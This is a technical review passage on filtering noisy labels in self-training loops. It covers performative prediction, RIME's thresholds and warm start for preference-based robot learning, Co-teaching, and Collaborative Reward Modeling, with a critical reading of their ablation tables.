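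Filtering barely changed accuracy when the label errors did little harm. With random errors in 30% of the labels, accuracy was 91.1% with the filter and 91.2% without it. Filtering lowered accuracy when it discarded too much data. With random errors in 70% of the labels, accuracy was 68.0% with a filter that kept only 15% of the images, compared with 80.9% with no filter.

Another experiment trained an image generator on a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing, with the digits counting as clean, and measured purity in each round. When the mixture contained 80% digits, the share of digits in the selected data first fell to 76.8%, then rose to 92.0% and reached 100% in the fifth round, so the loop corrected itself after a bad first selection. With 60% digits, the loop failed to correct itself. After five rounds the generator was still producing clothing, and the filter was selecting against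 the digits. Theorem 8 allows the minority pattern to prevail in this way from some starting points, though the theorem's assumptions don't hold for a generator.

### When wrong labels have high losses

Shen and Sanghavi left open why clean samples tend to have lower losses early in neural network training. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a proof for a simple case. Each input has a part that determines its true class and a random part specific to that input. A two-layer network learns from labels that are each flipped at random with probability below one half.

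Training then goes through two stages. In the first, the network learns the shared signal. By the end of it, every right label has a loss of at most ln 2, the loss at a probability of 0.5, and every wrong label has a loss of at least ln 2. A filter with *q* at 0.5 would therefore separate them perfectly. In the second stage, the network fits some of the wrong labels by memorising the random parts, and its errors on new data increase. In an experiment with photographs of two classes and 20% flipped labels, the network's agreement with the wrong labels fell at first and later rose to 100%.

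In the one-number model, the first stage brings every group above 0.5, where even a strict filter does no harm. The proof shows that such a moment exists, but there is no practical way to calculate it, and the paper suggests using validation accuracy as a guide. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) warns that the network has not yet fitted the right labels if filtering starts too early, and has begun to fit the wrong ones if it starts too late.

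The proof covers random flips, not consistent annotator bias, and the paper names noise that depends on the data as an open problem.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied a more general loop where a model's predictions change the data it later trains on. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write *D*(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Self-selection is a loop of this kind, where *D*(θ) is the set of labels that survive the filter.

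Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss ℓ on the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss has to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. It has to be smooth, so that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. And the data have to respond gradually to the model:

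$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|, \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

*W*₁ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, two models are at most half as far apart after one round and about a thousandth as far apart after ten.

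A hard filter fails this test in the one-number model. With *q* at 0.4, all the kept labels are wrong when *p* is just below 0.4, and 70% are right when *p* is just above it. An arbitrarily small change in the model can therefore move 0.7 of the probability from one label to the other, so no finite ε is large enough. The theorem's conclusion also fails, because the loop has two stable points, 0 and 1, instead of one.

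On a large dataset, the jump may be less abrupt. If the scores are widely spread, a small change in the model moves only a few pairs across the threshold, and ε is finite. ε is largest when many similar pairs are close to the threshold and cross it together.

The other two conditions are also a problem for reward models. The cross-entropy loss has a curvature of *p*(1 − *p*) in the score gap, which falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and approaches zero as the gap grows. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a quadratic penalty on the parameters restores strong convexity, but this doesn't help with a deep network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring convexity only in the predictions. It still requires that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in the data, which is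 the condition that a hard filter breaks.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that earlier work contains examples in which retraining diverges when εβ/γ is above 1. Failure can take different forms. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the data jump when the model crosses a threshold, which pushes the model back across it, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Self-selection instead pushes the model away from the threshold, so the model settles at a point that depends on where it started.

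### A stable model can be wrong

A stable model is consistent with its own training data, which is a weaker property than being correct. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest possible loss on the data it produces, and that loss can exceed the best model's by any amount.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best ones if the loss is strongly convex and the data respond gradually to the model. But "best" means the lowest loss on the data that the model produces. The bank's data are real repayments and defaults, while a filter's data are just the labels it kept. In the one-number model with *q* at 0.4, a model at *p* = 0 keeps only wrong labels and fits them perfectly, so its loss on the kept data is zero. A model at *p* = 1 also has a loss of zero. Both are stable and optimal by this measure, so only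 information from outside the loop can reveal that the first model gets every pair wrong.

### Weighting labels instead of dropping them

A filter can also reduce the weight of a suspicious label without removing it. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to combine a model's prediction with a noisy label in two-class problems where labels are flipped at random. For one of the two types of data it analyses, the best way is to use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds from the prediction by the odds that the label is right. The model then retrains on the resulting probabilities.

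This rule has no trap when applied to group B. The model starts at 0.27 and the noise rate is 30%. A right label raises the probability of the true order to 0.46, and a wrong label lowers it to 0.14. The average over all the labels is 0.37, so retraining moves the model closer to the truth. In the one-number model, the average is above the starting probability *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1. The contradicting labels always keep some influence, and since they are the majority, they eventually correct the model. This requires a noise rate that is below one half and reasonably well estimated.

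Javanmard and colleagues' full analysis gives a less optimistic result because it accounts for limited data per parameter. Their loop also reduces to a recursion in one number, the model's signal-to-noise ratio. They prove that a sufficiently poor initial model improves with each round, while a good one can get worse. The analysis requires a rule that changes gradually with the prediction, so it does not directly cover a filter that keeps only labels that match the model's predictions. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) found that such a filter works well in experiments, but it also left the theory of the filter for future work. Its theorem covers retraining on the model's predictions alone, with uniform noise.

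Javanmard and colleagues compared the two approaches on image tasks, training one layer on top of a fixed network with 45% of the labels flipped. Accuracy at distinguishing pho from ramen started at 58.1%. The hard filter raised it to 63.6% after one round and 64.9% after ten, while the weighted version raised it to 60.5% after one round and 76.6% after ten. On chest X-rays, the final scores were 70.0% and 71.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. A filter that keeps selecting the same labels should stall after a good first round, as the hard filter did on the food images, but with three runs per method and random label noise, this is weak evidence about biased preference labels.

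*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler safeguard for captioned images. The model first trains on all the data, then scores every image by how well it matches its caption. The best-scoring 30% or 40% get twice the weight in the next round, and the rest stays in the training data. The researchers warn that training only on the selected data could converge to a biased set of easy examples. Because harder examples stay in the data, the model can learn them and select them in a later round. On about 11.5 million image-caption pairs, this worked better than training on all the data equally or filtering with an existing model from OpenAI.

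The same safeguard has a limit in the one-number model. Suppose labels that agree with the model count double. If *p* is below 0.5 and 30% of the labels are wrong, the wrong labels have a total weight of 0.6 and the right ones 0.7. *p* therefore rises past 0.5, the right labels then count double, and *p* settles at 0.82. At a noise rate of 40%, the wrong labels have a weight of 0.8 and the right ones 0.6, so a group that starts with *p* below 0.5 stays there. The threshold between these outcomes is a noise rate of one third, which is within the 20–40% range that researchers cite for preference data.

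## Setting the filter: threshold, label flipping and starting point

Cheng and colleagues combined a moving threshold, label flipping and a warm start in their method, RIME, and tested how much each part contributes.

The simulated robots learn from comparisons of clips 50 time steps long. In most experiments, a script replaces the human annotator. It looks up the task's real reward, picks the clip with the higher total, and reverses its answer with a set probability, called the noise rate. Three tasks involve walking or running, and in the other three a robot arm presses a button, sweeps a ball into a hole or hammers in a screw. RIME builds on PEBBLE, an earlier method that trains on every label.

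### The lower threshold

RIME uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure the mismatch between a label and the model's prediction. When a label marks a single winner, this divergence equals the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose every right label has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives the true winner a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the other clip. A wrong label names that other clip, so

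$$\text{loss of a wrong label} \ \ge\ -\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right)\ \approx\ -\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

RIME's base threshold is −ln ρ + αρ, with α set to 0.5. If ρ is 0.2, the model assigns right labels a probability of at least 82% and wrong ones at most 18%. The threshold is then 1.71, so the filter keeps a label if the model assigns it a probability above about 18%.

The program can't measure ρ directly because the correct labels are unknown. Instead, it uses the largest loss among the labels it trained on in the previous round. For the first round, it sets ρ to infinity, which makes the threshold infinite, so the first batch goes into training unfiltered.

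Using the largest loss has the odd effect that one badly fitting label makes the filter stricter. If all the kept labels fit well and ρ is 0.01, the filter accepts any label with a probability above 1%. If one kept label fits badly and ρ is 0.69, every label needs a probability of about 49%. The approximation also breaks down for large ρ, because the exact bound keeps falling towards zero while RIME's formula reaches its minimum at ρ = 2 and then rises. The infinite starting value depends on this flaw, since the exact formula would reject every label in the first round.

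### Right labels with high losses

The derivation assumes much of what the filter is used to find out. The bound puts the losses of wrong labels above those of right ones only if ρ is below ln 2, or about 0.69. A right label has a loss above ln 2 whenever the model orders the pair wrongly, so the bound requires a model that already orders every correctly labelled pair correctly.

Suppose the model scores the worse clip 1 point higher. The right label then has a loss of 1.31, so ρ has to be at least 1.31, and the lower bound for wrong labels drops to 0.31. Some wrong labels can then have a much lower loss than some right ones, so no threshold separates the two.

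RIME's estimate of ρ doesn't reveal the problem. With ρ at 0.2, the right label in this example still passes, because its loss of 1.31 is below the threshold of 1.71. If the model is wrong by 2 points, the right label has a loss of 2.13 and the filter drops it, while a wrong label on the same pair would pass with a loss of 0.13. The dropped label doesn't count towards ρ, so ρ stays low even though the assumption has failed.

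### An allowance that shrinks

As the robot improves, it produces movements the reward model has never scored, and right labels for these can have high losses at first. RIME therefore adds an allowance to the base threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the losses, and β*ₜ* falls linearly from 3 to 1. On the walking tasks, this takes 60 passes of reward training. Training on Walker, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, has roughly 150 to 200 passes in total. If ρ is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.21 to 2.21, and the minimum probability a label needs to pass the filter rises from 4% to 11%.

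The thresholds in the actual runs ended up much stricter than that. Cheng and colleagues report final values of 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button-press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. At those values, the filter drops a correct label if the model is wrong by more than 0.5 points on Walker or 0.04 points on Button-press. RIME therefore ends close to a filter that keeps only the labels its model agrees with. In the one-number model of the previous section, *q* has risen from zero to between 0.38 and 0.49, and a misjudged group has to recover before *q* gets that high.

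The researchers also tried giving each pair its own threshold by basing the allowance on how much the three reward networks' predictions for that pair differed. This worked less well. They suggest that the differences jumped whenever new clips arrived, so the filter accepted the new labels too readily.

### The upper threshold

RIME flips a label when its loss exceeds 3 ln 10, or 6.91, meaning the model gives the label a probability below 0.1%. This threshold is easy to reach because the reward model scores each time step between −1 and 1 and adds up 50 steps, so an average difference of 0.14 per step between the two segments is enough.

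A newly flipped label has almost no effect on the scores. The model already gives it a probability above 99.9%, so its weight in training is below 0.001. It matters if other labels start to shrink the score gap, because it then counteracts them. Cheng and colleagues count the extra confidence as an advantage of flipping, but it is a disadvantage for pairs the model has ordered wrongly. RIME limits the damage by refiltering the original labels in each round, so if the gap shrinks, a flipped label is dropped instead.

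### The warm start

Before any labels arrive, the robot explores for a few thousand steps. It earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, measured by the distance to a near neighbour among them. PEBBLE also has this phase, but afterwards it keeps only the policy, the rule that picks the robot's actions. It resets the Q-function, which estimates future reward, and starts with an untrained reward model. RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward during this phase, then keeps the policy, the Q-function and the reward model.

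The warm start gives the filter a reward model that is better than random and makes the switch from the exploration reward to the learned one less abrupt. PEBBLE's performance drops sharply at that switch when the labels are noisy. On Walker and Quadruped with 30% noise, using the warm start made the drop smaller and the robot recovered sooner.

The exploration reward contains no information about what the annotator wants. A figure that walks reaches more new states than one lying on the floor, so the reward probably orders many pairs correctly on Walker. In a task that requires standing still, it would tend to order them backwards. All six tasks require movement, so the results don't show what happens when the starting signal is wrong. Because the filter keeps the whole first batch, the warm start can improve later selections only through what remains of it after the model trains on those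 labels.

### What each part contributes

Across five noise rates from 10% to 30%, RIME averaged 838 on Walker and 85.7% on Button-press, compared with 692 and 50.1% for PEBBLE. On Cheetah the two were nearly equal, at 602 and 605. Cheng and colleagues then removed the parts of RIME one at a time on Walker and Button-press. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs, as returns for Walker and success rates in per cent for Button-press. For comparison, RIME scored 959 on Walker when all labels were correct.

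| Warm start | Lower threshold | Flipping | Walker, 10% noise | Walker, 30% noise | Button-press, 10% noise | Button-press, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| yes | no | no | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| no | yes | yes | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| yes | no | yes | 886 ± 70 | 492 ± 188 | 89.8 ± 11.5 | 35.1 ± 24.1 |
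| yes | yes | no | 842 ± 107 | 693 ± 167 | 96.9 ± 4.0 | 51.4 ± 30.0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

On Walker with 30% noise, the two thresholds raise the return by 26 points without a warm start (431 to 457) and by 258 points with one (483 to 741). At 10% noise without a warm start, they lower the return from 749 to 688. One would expect this from the feedback loop.

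Five runs with spreads this large are too few to settle the matter, though. The gain of 258 has a standard error of about 90, so it is probably real. The gain of 26 and the loss of 61 have standard errors of about 110 and 86, so either could be chance. Even the difference between the two gains, 232 points, is only about 1.6 standard errors.

On Button-press, by contrast, the filter works well from a random start. With 30% noise, the thresholds raise the success rate by 43 points without a warm start and by 54 points with one. This may be partly because Button-press had 20,000 labels and Walker had 1,000. The researchers find the warm start most important when labels are scarce.

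The design also doesn't show why the warm start helps. Without any filter, it raises the Walker return by 72 points at 10% noise and 52 points at 30%. Those gains can't come from better selection, so they presumably come from the smoother switch between phases. With the filter on, the gain at 30% noise is 284 points. The extra gain may come from better first scores or from better behaviour, because a robot that hasn't forgotten how to move produces clips that are easier to tell apart. Training the robot with the warm-started reward model, but filtering the labels with a second model that had no warm start, could separate the two effects. The ablation doesn't include this run, and it measures returns, not the purity of the kept labels.

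### A fixed drop schedule

Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME with adaptive denoising training (ADT), a simpler filter that drops a growing share of the highest-loss labels. It comes from *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020), which deals with clicks and purchases that don't reflect what a user likes. The share dropped at training step *T* is

$$\epsilon(T)=\min(\alpha T,\ \epsilon_{\max})$$

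Here α is the rate of increase and is unrelated to RIME's α. The share starts at zero so that the model sees all the data first, rises smoothly so that it can learn to tell good examples from bad, and stops at a cap to limit how much data is lost. Measured losses support this timing. In a news dataset, clicks on articles that readers left within ten seconds had clearly higher losses than other clicks during the first 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the network had memorised both kinds, and their losses were similar.

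The cap for the robot tasks was 30%, reached after 100 steps on the walking tasks and 1,000 on the arm tasks. At a 30% noise rate, ADT scored 572 on Walker and 74.1% on Button-press, while RIME scored 741 and 80.0%.

This comparison is less favourable to RIME's thresholds than it looks. The researchers added ADT to PEBBLE, so it ran without a warm start. Without a warm start, RIME's thresholds scored 457 and 64.7%, below ADT on both tasks, although the spreads overlap. ADT did benefit from a cap equal to the true noise rate, which a developer would normally have to guess. Still, the results don't show that RIME's more complicated thresholds select better than a fixed schedule, because showing that would require testing ADT with the warm start too.

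### Robust losses and label smoothing

Another option is to keep every label but use a loss that gives badly fitting labels less influence, such as mean absolute error. If the model gives a label probability *p*, the label's influence is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) under mean absolute error, compared with 1 − *p* under cross-entropy. A label with a probability of 0.1% then has almost no influence, much as if a filter had dropped it.

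In a two-way choice, a right label and a wrong label on the same pair push the model equally hard under mean absolute error. If 70% of the labels in a group are right, the net push is towards the true order wherever the model starts, so the one-number model has no trap. But the push can be very weak. When the true order has a probability of 0.27, it is 0.08, compared with 0.43 under cross-entropy. In the experiments with 30% noise, mean absolute error came close to ADT on Button-press, at 71.2%, but reached only 453 on Walker, where labels and training time were limited. t-CE, a compromise between the two losses, scored 548 on Walker and 36.0% on Button-press.

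Label smoothing lowers the target for the labelled winner from 100%, here to 95%. This stops the score gap from growing without limit, but it treats right and wrong labels alike. It scored 425 on Walker, about the same as PEBBLE's 431. But Wang and colleagues report that smoothing helps with noisy preferences in language reward models, so the robot result may not apply to language models.

### Five students and a backflip

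To test RIME with people, Cheng and colleagues recruited five students with no background in robotics and told them only that a simulated one-legged robot should learn to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels to RIME and 100 to PEBBLE, in batches of ten. The program mixed the clips from both methods, so the students didn't know which method they were labelling for. Their labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward almost 40% of the time. The robot learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

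The result is surprising given the simulations. With 40% random noise and 1,000 labels, RIME reached only 498 on Walker. The researchers class its result on Cheetah as a failure, and ten times as many labels didn't reverse it. The students' disagreements were probably less harmful than random flips. Many may have been about clips of nearly equal quality, and some may reflect a different idea of a good backflip. The trial gives some support for using RIME with untrained annotators, but it covers one task and five people. The errors in the simulations behind the table are random, while *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses RIME to study errors that depend on the clips.

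### Starting from trusted labels or demonstrations

More recent work mostly replaces the exploration reward with something closer to the task. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, in which a small vision-language model labels most of the clips by comparing each frame with a written description of the task. ROVED first trains both the reward model and the vision-language model on 250 labels from a trusted source. It then applies RIME's thresholds with the same settings, but sends some of the labels between the two thresholds to the trusted source for a new judgement. ROVED matched PEBBLE's success rates with 50–80% fewer trusted labels.

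An earlier paper, *Preference VLM* (2025), shows why the trusted labels matter. When the same kind of filter worked on machine labels alone, the robot made little progress. The paper explains that the reward model learned from bad labels and the filter then amplified its errors. But training on unfiltered machine labels failed too, and the experiment didn't measure amplification separately, so it shows only that filtering did not make the machine labels usable.

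If only the middle band goes to a trusted source, a mistake shared by the vision-language model and the reward model is never reviewed, because the label has a low loss. Queries about randomly chosen pairs would sometimes catch such mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues tried random queries and got lower success rates, but that version also ran without the filter. A developer could reasonably use most of the query budget on the middle band and keep some for random pairs.

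Training can also start from expert demonstrations. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) first trained the robot to imitate one to three demonstrations, then filtered the preference labels with a group of reward models. On Button-press with 40% noise, the filter alone reached a success rate of about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised that to about 90%. PEBBLE with the same demonstration did far worse than this combination, so the filter and the good start each made the other more effective, as in RIME's Walker results. Because the demonstrations trained the robot's behaviour, not the reward model, this result supports the idea that RIME's warm start helps partly by producing better clips.

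### Strict or lenient, early or late

The clearest evidence on the filter's strictness comes from runs at a 30% noise rate in which Cheng and colleagues replaced RIME's moving lower threshold with a fixed one.

| Lower threshold | Probability a label needs | Walker | Button-press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 98 ± 92 | 36.8 ± 45.4 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 179 ± 165 | 64.8 ± 26.4 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 256 ± 88 | 58.0 ± 41.9 |
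| 1.1 | 33% | 468 ± 186 | 49.0 ± 37.6 |
| 1.3 | 27% | 325 ± 79 | 56.6 ± 34.0 |
| RIME's schedule | rises to 38% and 49% | 741 ± 139 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

On Walker, the strictest fixed threshold scored far below the 431 reached without a filter. At the start, the model gives each clip in a pair about 50%, so a 61% threshold rejects nearly everything. On Button-press, all five fixed thresholds had higher averages than the unfiltered runs. The most likely reason is again the number of labels. With 20,000, a strict filter can discard many correct labels and still leave enough, but with 1,000 it can't. A strict filter also helps more when the noise rate is high and the network is large enough to memorise the errors. A lenient filter is safer if some kinds of pairs are rare, because those pairs have few labels to lose.

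The timing of the filter's tightening seems to matter more than its final strictness. RIME's final thresholds are close to fixed values of 0.9 on Walker and 0.7 on Button-press, but its schedule scored 741 on Walker, against 256 for the fixed threshold, and 80.0% on Button-press, against 64.8%. This favours an early tolerant phase that ends before the network memorises the wrong labels. For Walker, the RIME paper recommends that the allowance reach its minimum between a third and a half of the way through training. This recommendation comes from the same task and noise rate as the main ablation, so other tasks may need different timing.

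If a filter keeps a fixed share of pairs, the obvious choice is the share with correct labels. Huang and colleagues kept 60%, and at 40% noise they found that shares between 50% and 65% worked similarly, with some loss at the extremes. A developer therefore needs only a rough estimate of the noise rate. However, *CleanRM* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming a single noise rate, and describes it as an unsolved problem to learn from a few clean labels when the rate varies from pair to pair.

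### Drop or flip

Cheng and colleagues write that flipping "always brings some improvements" in their ablation, but on Button-press with 10% noise, adding it to the warm start without the lower threshold lowered the success rate from 92.7% to 89.8%, a drop well within the spread. The largest gain was on the same task with 30% noise, where flipping raised the full method from 51.4% to 80.0%. On Walker it raised the return from 693 to 741, about half a standard error. They also found that Walker did better with a flipping threshold of 4 ln 10, which flips a label only if the model gives it a probability below 0.01%.

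Flipping can also help language models. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a model's scores contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, and the researchers flipped all of these. Language models trained on the flipped data improved more over their starting point than those trained on the original data, so the flips probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. But the flipped labels became the ground truth for all the other experiments in the paper, so any mistake the scoring model made would count as correct and the later results couldn't reveal it.

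Dropping is still the better default because a wrong flip does more harm than a wrong drop. Flipping is easiest to justify when labels are scarce, the errors are close to random and the model has already proved accurate on similar pairs. Even then, it makes sense to set the threshold as high as RIME does and keep the original labels.

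## Letting a second model choose the training pairs

Changing the threshold or adding a warm start still leaves a filter that judges labels by the scores of the model it trains. Peer selection separates the two jobs, so that each model trains on pairs another model has chosen. The idea comes from Co-teaching, for which Han and colleagues trained two image classifiers side by side. They repeated three steps on every batch of 128 images:

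1. Each network computes its loss on every image in the batch.
2. Each network picks the images it fits best.
3. Each network trains on the other network's picks.

The two networks have the same architecture but start from different random weights. At first they pass on everything, but over the first ten epochs the share they pass on falls to the share of labels that are correct.

If network A keeps a wrong label, network B trains on it, and the error can return to A only through the examples B later picks. Han and colleagues argue that the error weakens along the way, because B has learned different things and less readily fits labels that follow no pattern. They offer this as an intuition and leave the theory to future work.

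### Why the models have to make different mistakes

In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, the model orders the 200 pairs in group B wrongly, and 30% of all labels are wrong. Suppose a second model also makes 200 mistakes, some in group B and the rest elsewhere, and passes on only the labels that agree with its own ordering. The labels the first model receives for group B then depend on how many mistakes the two models share.

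| Share of group B the second model also gets wrong | Right labels passed on | Wrong labels passed on | Purity in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 112 | 12 | 90% |
| 50% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 70% | 42 | 42 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 0% |

If the two models' mistakes were independent, the overlap would be 20%. An overlap of 100% is equivalent to self-selection. Below 70%, right labels outnumber wrong ones, so training corrects the first model, provided it treats the pairs in B alike.

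Overall purity is 90.3% in every row because the second model always makes 200 mistakes in total, so it can't show whether the exchange is working. Similarly, when Han and colleagues tested on MNIST with half the labels wrong at random, Co-teaching and a single network choosing its own images reached about the same purity, but Co-teaching classified the test images more accurately, at 91.3% against 90.1%.

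Exchanging labels can also spread a mistake. In the one-number model with the threshold *q* at 0.4, if a model gives the true order a probability of 0.2 and filters its own labels, that probability falls to 0. Suppose it instead exchanges labels with a second model that starts at 0.5. The second model passes on every label, which raises the first model's probability, but the first passes on only wrong labels, which lower the second's.

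If both models train in small steps of equal size, the first climbs past 0.4 before the undecided model drops below that value, and both end at 1. If the first model starts at 0.1 instead, the undecided model drops below 0.4 first, and both end at 0. The outcome changes at a starting value of about 0.16. A second model can therefore correct one that starts moderately wrong, but if the first starts badly wrong, it can make the better model wrong too.

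### Co-teaching against a single network

Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with a version of MentorNet in which a single network selects its own low-loss images. They tested random label errors, which can change an image's label to any other class, and paired errors, which always change a given class to the same wrong one. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

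| Dataset and label errors | No filter | One network, own picks | Two networks, exchanged picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50% random | 66.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, 45% paired | 56.5 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% paired | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 25.2 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% paired | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

The second network helped in all six cases, and on each dataset it helped most with paired errors. These resemble errors in preference data more closely, since the only possible wrong label there is the other output. Self-selection also did better than no filtering in five of the six cases, often by a wide margin, so accumulated error did not usually cancel the benefit of filtering.

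The share of images dropped mattered at least as much as the second network. On MNIST with paired errors, dropping 45% of each batch gave the 87.6% in the table, dropping about 56% gave 97.9%, and dropping about 68% gave 69.5%. Han and colleagues set the share using the true noise rate.

### What happens as the models converge

In the one-number example, both models end at the same value whether or not the exchange succeeds. Yu, Han and colleagues observed this convergence in real networks in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019). They trained pairs of small networks on MNIST ten times and measured the gap between each pair's predicted probabilities, which shrank steadily under Co-teaching. They argue that once the gap has closed, Co-teaching works like a single network choosing its own data.

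Agreement on correct answers does no harm, but once both models share a mistake, letting the second model choose the pairs is no more likely to correct it than self-selection would be.

Their remedy, Co-teaching+, adds a step before the exchange. The networks first drop every image on which their predictions agree. Each then picks its low-loss images from the rest and passes them to the other. This kept the networks from becoming alike in the MNIST test, and Yu and colleagues report better accuracy than Co-teaching on noisy image datasets. But selecting images by disagreement alone helped little when Han and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong at random. Training on every image the networks disagreed about reached 51.5% accuracy, compared with 48.9% without a filter.

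The remedy may transfer badly to preference pairs. When two equally accurate models pick different winners, each is right half the time. By the purity formula, a filter that is right half the time leaves purity unchanged, so at a noise rate of 30%, the labels that pass between the models are still 30% wrong. Selection improves on this only if a model's more confident choices are more often correct. Selection is easier with ten classes, because a wrong label often matches neither network's prediction. Pairs that both models order the same way drop out of training, so training neither directly reinforces nor directly corrects a mistake the models share.

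Two models with different weights can still make the same mistakes. In *CLS*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) had two image classifiers exchange confident pseudo-labels for unlabelled photographs. The networks' weights stayed well apart during training, but their pseudo-labels became more alike. A developer therefore has to compare the models' predictions to find out whether the second model is still useful.

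### Collaborative Reward Modeling step by step

Collaborative Reward Modeling applies the exchange to preference pairs and adds an ordering. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models, in most experiments both built on a language model with 3 billion parameters, for two passes through the data. Each pass goes as follows:

1. One of the models scores every pair. The program ranks the pairs by reward margin, the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, with the largest margin first.
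2. The program takes the pairs in that order, in batches of 64. Each model computes its loss on the batch and picks the pairs with the lowest loss.
3. Each model trains on the other's picks.

The models keep 80% of each batch when the researchers flip 0% or 20% of the labels, and 70% when they flip 40%. After training, the developer keeps only the model that does better on held-out data.

Zhang and colleagues order the pairs this way because the exchange can spread errors, as in the example that starts at 0.1. Both models train on easy pairs first so that they reach a similar level before training on the difficult and mislabelled ones.

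The ordering also changes which pairs the filter removes. A pair's loss depends only on its margin, so ranking by margin is the same as ranking by loss. Pairs whose labels contradict the model gather in the last batches, and the filter still keeps 70% or 80% of each batch. It drops the pairs with the highest loss in every batch, including the easy ones, instead of those with the highest loss in the whole dataset. This removes fewer wrong labels, but it also keeps the filter from removing all the right labels in a group like B. That may be part of why the ordering helps, although Zhang and colleagues don't test it. This explanation could apply only to the second pass, because neither model has learned from any preferences when the program ranks the pairs for the first.

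### The measured cost of self-selection

To test the parts of the method separately, Zhang and colleagues trained several variants on HH-RLHF and scored them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs a model orders correctly. HH-RLHF already contains wrong labels, so 0% in the table means that none were added.

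| Variant | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model: no ordering, no filter | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model filtering by its own loss | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| One model with the ordering, no filter | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Two models exchanging pairs, no ordering | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full method: exchange and ordering | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

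The self-selecting model scores 2.2 to 3.9 points below the model with the ordering and no filter, but 3.1 to 4.7 points above the standard model. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low score to confirmation bias. They don't say in the main text or the appendix whether the self-selecting model also used the ordering, and both the size and direction of the effect of self-selection depend on that.

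If the self-filtering model also used the ordering, the filter is its only difference from the ordered model, and filtering by its own loss lowered performance by up to 3.9 points. The claim that a reward model does worse filtering by its own loss than with no filter holds only in that case. Otherwise, the right comparison is with the standard model, and self-selection helped.

Exchanging pairs beats self-selection by 5.8 to 6.8 points if the self-selecting model used the ordering and by 3.7 to 4.7 if it didn't. This is the best direct measurement so far of how much self-selection harms a reward model for language. The ordering alone gives about two thirds of the full method's gain over the standard model, for instance 7.1 of 9.9 points at 40% flipped.

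Zhang and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of runs for these differences. The differences also depend on the share of pairs kept. They tried dropping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of each batch, and scored every setting on RewardBench itself. With 40% of pairs flipped, dropping 30% gave the 74.36 in the table, but dropping 10% or 40% gave about 69.8, which is below the ordered model with no filter. They don't report what share the self-selecting model kept, and a badly chosen share could account for its whole deficit against the ordered model.

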